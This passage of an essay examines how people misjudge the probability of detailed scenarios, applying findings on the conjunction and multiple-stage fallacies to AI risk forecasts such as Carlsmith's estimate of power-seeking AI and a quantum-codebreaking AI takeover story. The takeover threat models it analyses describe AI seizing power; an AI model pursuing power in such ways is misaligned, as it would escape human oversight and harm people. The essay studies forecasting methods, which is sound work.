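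A list of causes also affects how people judge the causes it leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier, using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The 93 people who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch. Another 29 people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and attributed 22.7% of failures to "all other problems" when the figure should have been 61.1%.

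Slovic and colleagues repeated the test on car mechanics with about 15 years' experience. With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed, the mechanics' figure for "other" should have risen from 6% to 44.1%, but it reached only 21.5%. They moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "other", while ordinary participants with the same tree moved about a sixth. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as everyone else, which seems a little harsh given that difference. The groups were small, with 13 mechanics seeing the full tree and 16 the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

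Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Such trust would be fairly sensible, and a reader might trust a well-known expert's threat scenario in the same way. Whatever the reason, a story about one route to disaster can make that route seem too likely, and make unmentioned routes and unmentioned ways of preventing the disaster seem too unlikely.

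Imagining several futures in detail can also distort judgment, even among good forecasters. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports on almost 20 years of predictions by political and economic experts. The experts typically rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, and they were barely more accurate than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. The "foxes", who combined many small ideas and changed their minds readily, did better than the "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

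Tetlock also had experts imagine in detail how different futures might come about, including one in which Quebec left Canada and others in which the country held together. Only one could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. After the exercise they added up to more, as support theory predicts. This time the foxes did worse than the hedgehogs, because they could see how each story might come true, while hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't suit their big idea. Tetlock, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues later gave forecasters scenario training that included a warning against totals above 1 (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014).

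### What people mean by "probable"

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people who choose the feminist bank teller are making a sensible inference about what the question means. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible, or supported by evidence, and Linda's description does support her being a feminist. People also expect what they are told to be relevant, so if a friend describes Linda's politics and then asks about her life now, they assume the politics matter to the answer. The word "and" is ambiguous too. A shop that offers a discount to "students and pensioners" doesn't require anyone to be both.

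Asking "how many?" leaves less room for such readings, and it reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many men in a survey of 100 fit each description, only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Both sides of the dispute accept that frequencies help, but they disagree about why. Tversky and Kahneman think counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it mostly removes the ambiguity of "probable".

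Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of the objection. They asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not. They also offered students a bet whose wording included neither "probable" nor "and". A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can only appear if the shorter sequence does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one.

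Tversky and Kahneman also considered whether people prefer the more informative answer. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though it is less likely to be right. Someone asked what Linda is doing these days might well mention feminism for the same reason. They thought this preference could make the error more tempting, but it does not explain why people lose bets by making the error.

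Later experiments controlled the wording more tightly. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues used bets and statements in which "and" could only mean that both parts were true, and the fallacy remained just as frequent. In 2004 Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson asked people whether a randomly chosen Scandinavian was most likely to have blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, or blond hair and eyes that weren't blue. The third option makes it hard to read "blond hair" as "blond hair but not blue eyes". Many people still chose blond hair and blue eyes, and they did so about as often when asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

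So ambiguity explains some of the errors, and in some problems most of them, but the rest are real mistakes. The ambiguity also matters in practice, because a reader who calls *AI 2027* "plausible" may mean that it is likely, or only that its events follow sensibly from one another, and a writer can easily mistake the second meaning for the first.

### Applying this to AI scenarios

None of these experiments used an AI scenario, but AI scenarios also contain causes, motives and details that fit what the reader already believes. Most of the experiments added one event to one sentence. A 40-minute video adds dozens of events, which might lead viewers to overestimate the probability even more or might make them suspicious, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

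A simple precaution is to write down a probability for the bare outcome before reading the story. Suppose a reader gives a 2% chance that an AI will seize power by some date, then reads the codebreaker scenario and feels that it has a 5% chance by the same date. These estimates are inconsistent, because the scenario is only one way an AI could seize power. The reader must raise the first estimate or lower the second. Raising the first is reasonable if the story contained new information, such as how many organisations still use breakable encryption. If it added only a character and a setting, the reader should lower the second. It may also help to ask how many of 100 possible futures would include each event, though nobody can count futures as one can count men in a survey.

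The experiments don't show how much to lower the probability of every detailed scenario. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results don't measure how common such errors are elsewhere. In their own forecasting questions, adding a cause multiplied the estimate by about 3.4 in the Polish case but only 1.4 for the flood. They think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

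A finding about how readers judge scenarios cannot show that a scenario is false. An exact prediction of almost any past year's events would have been extremely improbable when written, yet correct. Detail gives a sceptic reason to distrust the feeling that a scenario is likely, but the sceptic still has to examine the links between its steps. The sceptic also has to consider other routes to the same outcome, since Bar-Hillel's bets suggest that people underrate outcomes that can happen in many ways. Splitting a scenario into stages can also lead to an estimate of its probability that is far too low.

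Detail also makes reassuring stories seem likelier than they are. In one such story, a junior engineer might spot the danger in time, two rival governments sign a treaty in Geneva, and a research team find the missing safety method that spring. Each detail makes the happy ending easier to picture, but this version of it happens only if all three come true.

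## How splitting a claim into stages can make it look impossible

Readers who have learned to distrust detailed stories can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a plausible event as nearly impossible. Almost anything that happens needs many other things to happen first. A sceptic can list them, give each a modest probability, multiply the probabilities, and get a number close to zero. Yudkowsky writes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that he used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people defend the tiny number by warning about the conjunction fallacy.

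His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and $0.5^6$ is about 1.6%.

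By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at about 75%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote an article called *How I Acted Like A Pundit And Screwed Up On Donald Trump*.

The original 2% may still have been reasonable, as Yudkowsky concedes. If Trump had a 40% chance at each of the first four stages and an 87% chance at each of the last two, the total would still be about 2%, and those stage probabilities would also fit the market odds in March. The March odds contradicted only the idea that a candidate who had already won so much would still face a coin toss at each remaining stage.

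### Where the numbers go wrong

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured Trump as he looked in August 2015 and asked how well that candidate would collect delegates the next spring. But a candidate who gets that far has beaten expectations several times, and whatever explains those wins will probably help him again. Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but people change their minds much less over a surprise they imagine than over one they see. If a woman imagines that her brother, who never exercises, has finished a half marathon, she may still doubt that he could run a full one. If she had watched him come third, she would wonder what else she had got wrong about him.

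A list can also include stages that the outcome doesn't need. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a version of Yudkowsky's text on the reference site Arbital, uses Silver's last stage as the example, because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. Yudkowsky had originally written that this kind of error didn't matter much in Silver's case. That seems right, because a stage that becomes a formality can be given a probability of nearly 100%, which barely lowers the total probability. The error is more serious when the author has left out a separate route to the outcome.

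People also avoid figures close to 0% or 100%. To match the markets in March, a forecaster had to give Trump roughly a 90% chance of getting the delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Yudkowsky points out that these figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to anyone who has read that events people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time. But if ten stages each really have a 95% chance, the outcome has a 60% chance, and someone who cautiously says 80% for each stage gets 11%. One commenter objected that people are usually too confident, not too cautious. They can be both here, because multiplying overly cautious figures for the stages makes them too confident that the outcome won't happen.

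The error grows with the number of stages, and a sceptic who already has a conclusion in mind will be tempted to add more. The first link in the codebreaker scenario was that someone builds a large enough quantum computer, with an illustrative probability of 0.8. A sceptic might split this into raising the money, finding a workable design, making the parts and assembling them. For the link to stay at 0.8, each of the four stages needs a probability of about 0.95. If the sceptic gives each of them 0.8, the link falls to 0.41 and the whole chain from 0.33 to 0.17, without any new evidence about quantum computers. Support theory would predict this lower estimate, because listing the stages draws attention to the ways the project could fail.

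### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work for him. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his figures were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had used a single chain of stages because he saw scanning the brain and running it on a computer as the only serious route to revival. The chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic that he put the chance of physical revival below 0.1%. He also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

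Kaufman conceded that his first version had needed work, because its many categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages going well and then fully account for how surprising that would be. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that he would get frozen and stay frozen. If he did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology to revive him. Kaufman's model had about thirty probabilities, and nobody can think through every such explanation for all of them.

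Kaufman generally recommends stages because they make people think through the steps, which helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of being too optimistic about plans. Businesses use stages to estimate how many people who see an offer will buy, and he says this works much better than a single guess. A former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its best forecasters used stages all the time. This is only a recollection, and a business can measure how many customers drop out at each step, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. The evidence against stages is also thin, since Yudkowsky gives two examples and Kaufman says it would take many more to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

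The chain rule guarantees that multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct total, however many stages there are. The fallacy must therefore come from mistakes in choosing the stages or estimating their probabilities.

Carlsmith adds that when an argument has very few premises, it can be easy to overlook how much has to be true. A garden wedding, for example, needs dry weather, a neighbour who doesn't mind the band, and a grandfather who can manage the steps, even though it sounds like one event. He also notes that a bias in one estimation method doesn't show that another method is better.

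### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 is a good test, because he knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to avoid it.

| Premise | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | More specialised systems may do the work as well |
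| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | Training may remove most of the tendency, and tests may expose the rest |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
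| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Carlsmith tested whether the number of premises had distorted his total of about 5%. He rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reversed the argument to estimate the chance of things going well, and got about 95%. These are modest checks, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent and admits he was used to thinking in six premises.

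He calls the 5% a lower bound because somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system that lacked one of the abilities in the first premise might also still seek power. But he thinks the premises represent his main doubts fairly well, and says he would be much less worried if he learned that one was false.

A fairly small change of mind could account for his later figure of more than 10%, because raising both 40% figures to 57% doubles the product. Treating the first two premises as certain also doubles it, and anyone impressed by AI progress since 2021 might now do that.

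Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises. For thirteen of the fifteen possible pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. We would expect this if people answer separate questions from one general outlook, such as a belief that incentives usually outweigh caution, but the evidence is weak because the group was small and the pairs overlap.

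The way you average reviewers' estimates affects the total. Suppose one reviewer gives each of six premises a 90% probability, another gives each 40%, and you trust them equally. If you average their estimates premise by premise, you get 65% for each premise and a total of about 7.5%. If you calculate each reviewer's total first and then average the two, you get about 27%. The 27% is the better estimate if one of the reviewers has the right overall outlook, as in the earlier example of fast and slow progress.

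### Ten links to cheap human-level AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) splits the claim into more stages and gets a much lower probability. It was written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The paper defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which it takes to be $25 an hour, so a machine as clever as a person would not count if it were too expensive to replace one.

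The ten figures multiply to 0.4%. The last column compares each with events up to December 2026. None of the ten is settled, but the case for doubting four of them has weakened.

| Link, given the earlier ones | Figure in 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Doubt weaker: AI agents can finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day |
| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Doubt weaker for work on a computer, open for physical work |
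| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | Doubt weaker: AI already does some skilled work cheaply |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Open: production is far below what they thought necessary |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power stations | 46% | Doubt weaker: chip production for AI has grown very fast, though limits remain |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Open: no government has halted development |
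| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Open |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Open: it hasn't so far |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | Open: none has so far |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | Open: none has so far |

For the algorithms stage, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to tasks that AI had failed at for years. Self-driving cars had taken far longer than their makers promised, and researchers still couldn't get a simulated worm with 302 neurons to crawl or eat. GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, had little ability to plan or reflect. Since then, AI agents have learned to plan and carry out long tasks, and Waymo sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities. But AI systems still make errors that a careful person wouldn't, so it's still uncertain whether this stage will be achieved.

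Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their doubt about learning on how people learn. A skilled worker needs 20 to 30 years of practice in which each attempt builds on the last, and an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef can. They reasoned that even if an AI could learn as well as a person, trained AI chemists and lawyers might not exist until 2073. But developers have mostly avoided this route by training a model on an enormous amount of text and then letting many copies practise at once, which is close to one of the alternatives that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had listed. This approach works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, and it doesn't speed up physical tasks such as baking a soufflé.

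The cost link has the lowest probability, and most of the physics in the argument concerns it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ calculations a second. On the chips of 2023, that would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better chips to cut it by a factor of only 10 to 100, partly because transistors face a physical limit on how little energy they can use. The rest would have to come from AI that needs less computing than a brain. They didn't know how much AI would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more.

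In their model, AI at the bottom of that range would have a 98% chance of being cheap enough, while AI that needed as much computing as a whole brain would have almost no chance. So the 16% mostly reflects uncertainty about how much computing intelligence takes. Even if the limit on transistors is exactly as they described, AI could still be cheap enough. Today's AI agents do skilled computer work for a tiny fraction of $250,000 an hour, which suggests that the lower end of the range deserves more weight, though these agents can't yet do nearly everything a person can.

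The need for robots is a better reason for doubt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that doing 10% of the world's work might take 40 million new robots a year, each costing about $200,000 and lasting 20,000 hours. They invited readers who think AI could transform the world without robots to set the probability of this step to 100%.

The chances of avoiding each of the five kinds of derailment multiply to 38%, so the total could not exceed that even if every technical link were certain. These figures assume that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come in the last five years, which leaves a long time for something to go wrong. The two forecasters say that anyone who expects it within five or ten years should cut the risks of derailment substantially. News that makes the technical links more likely to hold soon should therefore also raise these five figures. The years that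 have already passed without a derailment have a smaller effect. If the risks from war, pandemics and depression are constant over time, the chance of avoiding all three has risen only from 60% to about 66%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered whether their framework was a trick, since multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. They answered that their links were broad enough to cover many routes and that their figures were conditional. For example, they thought war would be more likely in a world close to AGI, because a rival country might attack before it lost its power. They also applied the framework to the year 2100 and got 41%, which shows that a long chain doesn't have to produce a tiny probability.

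They did less to guard against giving each stage a middling probability. They found it hard to go as high as 80% for the algorithms or above 80% for avoiding war. One of their principles was to avoid extreme confidence without a good argument, such as a law of physics. That principle is sensible for a single forecast, but applying it to ten stages in a row gave them a probability of 0.4%, or odds of about 250 to 1 against. They argued that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks, and listed twenty ways for transformative AGI not to arrive by 2043 beside two ways for it to arrive. They admitted that the list could just as well have had two ways to fail and twenty to succeed.

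Setting the first three links to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged raises the total from 0.4% to about 10%. Treating the link for chips and power as certain too raises it to 23%. So 0.4% now looks too low, but the deadline is still 16 years away. If transformative AGI arrives by then, that will be strong evidence against the forecast, but if it doesn't, we'll have learned little about whether the right figure was 0.4% or 20%.

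### Telling a fair chain from an unfair one

Start with any link that the outcome could do without: it needs broader wording, or the total needs an allowance for other routes.

The next step is to suppose one has just learned that the earlier stages happened. In the codebreaker scenario, this means imagining a report that the quantum computer has been running for a month, then asking what made that possible and whether the same thing would help the AI get access to it. An author who has done this should be able to name some figures that changed as a result, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can. If none changed, the figures are probably not conditional on the earlier stages.

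It also helps to estimate two neighbouring stages together, without looking at the earlier figures. Someone who gives 0.8 to building the machine and 0.8 to keeping it running is committed to 0.64 for both. If they say 0.75 when asked about both at once, at least one of the three figures is wrong, and they should find out which before multiplying anything else.

Another test is to apply the same method to the past. In 1990 a sceptic could have listed ten things that had to go right before most adults carried a phone with a camera and a map in it, including light batteries, cheap screens and many radio masts. Multiplying ten chances of 70% gives about 3%. The sceptic would have wrongly dismissed the smartphone, so a low figure reached the same way shouldn't reassure anyone about AI. But plenty of forecasts from that time failed, so a good method also has to give low probabilities for things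 that didn't happen, such as the widespread use of flying cars.

Lists of ways a disaster could happen need the same scrutiny, because moderate estimates for each one push the total up. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance to avoid seeming dismissive, the disaster comes out 65% likely. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total is just under 10%.

The accusation needs checking too. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate without showing what is wrong with it. A critic should be able to say which figure is too low and give a better one.

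## What it takes to call a technology possible

Correcting the figure for a technical link requires knowing how far the technology has developed. The word "possible" is too vague for this, because it covers both a flat on the Moon, which nobody has built, and a flat in Leeds, which people can rent today.

### A scale for technical claims

It helps to place each claim on a scale of seven grades.

| Grade | What it means | Example |
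|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by physical law | No machine can do it at any price | An engine that runs for ever without fuel |
| Not forbidden | Known physics doesn't rule it out | A ship that carries people to another star within a lifetime |
| Designed on paper | Someone has worked out, with numbers, how it could function | A cable from the ground into space for lifts to climb |
| Partly demonstrated | Some essential parts work, or the whole works below the required standard | A fusion power station |
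| Demonstrated | Someone has made the whole thing work at least once | Landing people on the Moon |
| Produced at scale | Manufacturers can make as many as the scenario needs | Passenger jets |
| Available to this actor by this date | The person or AI in the scenario can get one and use it in time | A seat on tomorrow's flight to Rome, for someone with a passport and the fare |

A grade applies to a specific claim, not a whole field. Physicists have fused hydrogen for decades. In December 2022, a US laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it, although the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. Both results count as demonstrated, but a power station that sells electricity from fusion does not.

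A technology can meet all the other grades without meeting the last, and it can also lose the last grade after reaching it. Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

### From "not forbidden" to "available"

Most threat scenarios need the last grade, but the available evidence often supports only one of the first few. A writer telling the codebreaker story might start with the true statement that physics allows a large quantum computer. A page later, the writer says the AI "could" design one, and by the end of the chapter the AI has one running in a rented warehouse. The meaning of "could" has shifted from no law of nature preventing the machine to the AI actually building it in the time the story allows.

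Scenario writers can also go too far when only one part of a technology has been shown to work. For example, someone moves one atom in a laboratory, and the scenario includes a factory that moves trillions of them without a mistake.

Writers also suggest that an AI far cleverer than any engineer could perhaps skip the missing grades and go straight from the idea to the machine. Sometimes this is reasonable, because getting from "not forbidden" to "designed on paper" is mostly thinking. The later grades also require ordering parts, preparing samples and finding out why the last test failed. An AI might do this work much faster than people, but how much faster is a separate assumption that needs its own evidence. To judge whether intelligence would be enough, a reader can ask whether the project lacks an idea, a measurement or a factory.

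Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they go from "nobody can do this" to "nobody ever will".

### Readiness levels and exploratory engineering

In 1974, NASA researcher Stan Sadin drew up the first *technology readiness levels*, a scale for grading how developed a technology is. Armed forces and research funders now use a version with nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 2, someone has described a use for them, and at level 3, a laboratory experiment has shown that the critical function works. Engineers test the components together in the laboratory for level 4 and in realistic conditions for level 5. They test a prototype in realistic conditions for level 6 and in the real setting, which for NASA is space, for level 7. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9, it has flown a successful mission.

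These levels stop people from passing off a drawing as a prototype. They don't show how long the next level will take to reach, or whether anyone can reach it. They are also based on the assumption that the technology's owner is the one who wants to use it. A missile at level 9 is ready for the army that bought it, but an AI would still have to get control of the missile before firing it.

*Exploratory engineering* is a way of studying machines that nobody can build yet. The term comes from Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise nanotechnology. The designer uses only well-tested science to work out what someone with better tools could make. Since no one can test the result, the designer leaves wide safety margins and chooses machines that are easy to analyse over ones that would work better. In 1903, 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit, the Russian schoolteacher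 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar when he calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could leave the Earth.

If the analysis is right, it gives a lower limit on what future engineers could do. It doesn't show when they could do it, or that anyone can get from today's tools to the ones the design needs. A wide margin protects only against errors in the quantities the designer thought about. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, left a reaction out of their calculations.

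### How strong is the limit?

A claim that a technology is impossible may rest on a physical law, a theorem, an unproved conjecture or the fact that nobody has managed it yet. These grounds deserve very different amounts of trust.

A well-tested physical law is the strongest reason to call a technology impossible, provided that the law applies. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity without violating the conservation of energy, because it collects the other two units from the air outside. Anyone who cites a law to rule out a machine has to show that the machine would break it.

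A proved theorem is certain, but only under its own conditions. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no one can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. The theorem doesn't cover Archimedes' method, which works if you make two marks on the ruler. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes that people "knew" for a long time that the construction was impossible, though they had no proof and no idea what one would look like.

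A November 2026 result on multiplying two square grids of numbers reminded Gasarch of this. Computers do this calculation constantly, and the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for grids with $n$ rows. In October OpenAI had brought the exponent down to 2.25, and in November it proved that no method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can go lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, remembers colleagues who had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. Gasarch points out that a method that works on the individual bits of the numbers might still be faster, although few people expect it.

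Researchers can believe a conjecture for decades without a proof. Encryption, including the lattice schemes meant to resist quantum computers, depends on such conjectures. How much trust they deserve depends on why people believe them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives the reasons Gasarch wrote down in autumn 2024 for believing a conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A known method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers, and most experts thought no method could lower the exponent. Gasarch's reasons were that many people had tried and failed to lower it, and that he thought the conjecture was true.

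He had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. Among all problems whose answers are quick to check, a quick method for solving any one of the hardest would give quick methods for solving the rest. No comparable theorem supported the conjecture about 3SUM.

In October 2026 an Anthropic model found a method for 3SUM that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. This disproves the conjecture that the exponent can't be lower than 2, but for a list of a million numbers the lower exponent would save only about 1% of the running time, even if each step took no longer than before.

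The weakest limit is that nobody has succeeded so far, and how much this counts depends on who tried and for how long. Fifty years of failure by thousands of able people is better evidence than a year of failure by one team. Even such a long record can mislead, as the next case shows.

### A limit that fell in October 2026

Suppose a host is choosing party guests under a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". The problem of finding a guest list that meets every condition, or showing that none exists, is called 3-SAT. With 30 possible guests there are about a billion lists to try, and each additional guest doubles the number.

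Researchers had found methods in which each extra guest (a *variable*, in the general problem) multiplies the work by about 1.3 instead of 2. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no method can get this factor below some fixed number greater than 1. More exactly, they proposed that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for the hardest cases with $n$ variables.

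Experts knew that this was an assumption. Beame's University of Washington course notes, *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024), presented such hypotheses as a reasonable guess after the best methods had barely improved on brute force in more than 50 years. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future. Both claims were fair, since the stronger version was disproved ten years later, with an AI.

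OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own a day later. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core method on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

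$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the factor per variable gets as close to 1 as you like.

Fortnow points out that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. The result also leaves P versus NP open.

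Hundreds of papers had shown that some other problem must be hard if ETH is true. Those proofs are still correct, but because ETH is false, they no longer show that the problems are hard, though the problems may still be. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds many of these results on a hypothesis from 1990 that the new methods don't contradict. This hypothesis rules out running times such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$, where the exponent is $n$ raised to a fixed power below 1. For one routing problem on flat maps with $n$ junctions, ETH had ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, or $n^{0.5}$. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out $n^{0.49}$. The loss is small, but the new results, like the old ones, depend on an unproved conjecture.

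Some conjectured limits have been proved true, so the recent disproofs do not show that most are false. Gasarch counts three famous ones that were disproved that autumn and one, the Unique Games Conjecture, that OpenAI proved. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved another, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. These are the cases that made the news, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given in the batch released that October. A sceptic whose case depends on an unproved conjecture should therefore allow for some chance that the conjecture is false, and a larger chance than in 2024.

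### Why the refutation gives no fast program

A running time like the one above describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit. It leaves out constants, so a method can be faster for large enough $n$ and still be slower on every problem anyone will ever have.

The formula shows how slowly the advantage arrives. Suppose the constant hidden by the $O$ is 1, which is generous, and take logarithms to base 2. With 65,536 variables, $\log n$ is 16, so $\log\log n$ and $\sqrt{\log n}$ are both 4. They cancel, leaving an exponent of $n$, the same as for trying every combination. Reducing the exponent to $n/2$ requires $2^{256}$ variables, about a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

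The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own settings to calculate when its method starts to do more than try every combination. The better of its two versions needs at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the conditions on the host's list), so on any problem that fits in a computer's memory it is just exhaustive search. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, made a similar calculation for Anthropic's method and then lowered the threshold. In the easiest case, where there are as many clauses as variables, the method starts to beat the best older ones at about $2^{420}$ clauses, down from $2^{33858}$. For 3-SAT in general, the figure is still around $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ variables. Majdoddin also argues that no method with the same basic structure could bring that figure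 below about $2^{6000}$, so better bookkeeping won't make the method practical.

Someone could still find a method with a different structure. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a method for linear programming, which businesses use for tasks such as planning deliveries, was fast in the mathematical sense. In practice it was slower than the method people already used. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found another that was both fast in that sense and useful in practice. The refutation of ETH removes a reason for thinking that nobody could do the same for 3-SAT.

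ETH did little to rule out practical programs, because it concerned only the hardest cases. Engineers routinely solve problems of this kind with millions of variables when they check chip designs, since real problems tend to have a structure that a program can exploit. A scenario in which an AI solves a particular logic problem therefore never conflicted with ETH, and the refutation doesn't make the scenario much more likely. The writer has to show that a program can solve the problems the scenario depends on.

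### Drexler's molecular machines

For years, Eliezer Yudkowsky has used tiny self-replicating machines made of a diamond-like material as an example of how an AI could defeat humanity. Around 2021 he began calling them "diamondoid bacteria". Chemists use *diamondoid* for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but some supporters of the idea use it for almost any material that is strong and stiff at that scale.

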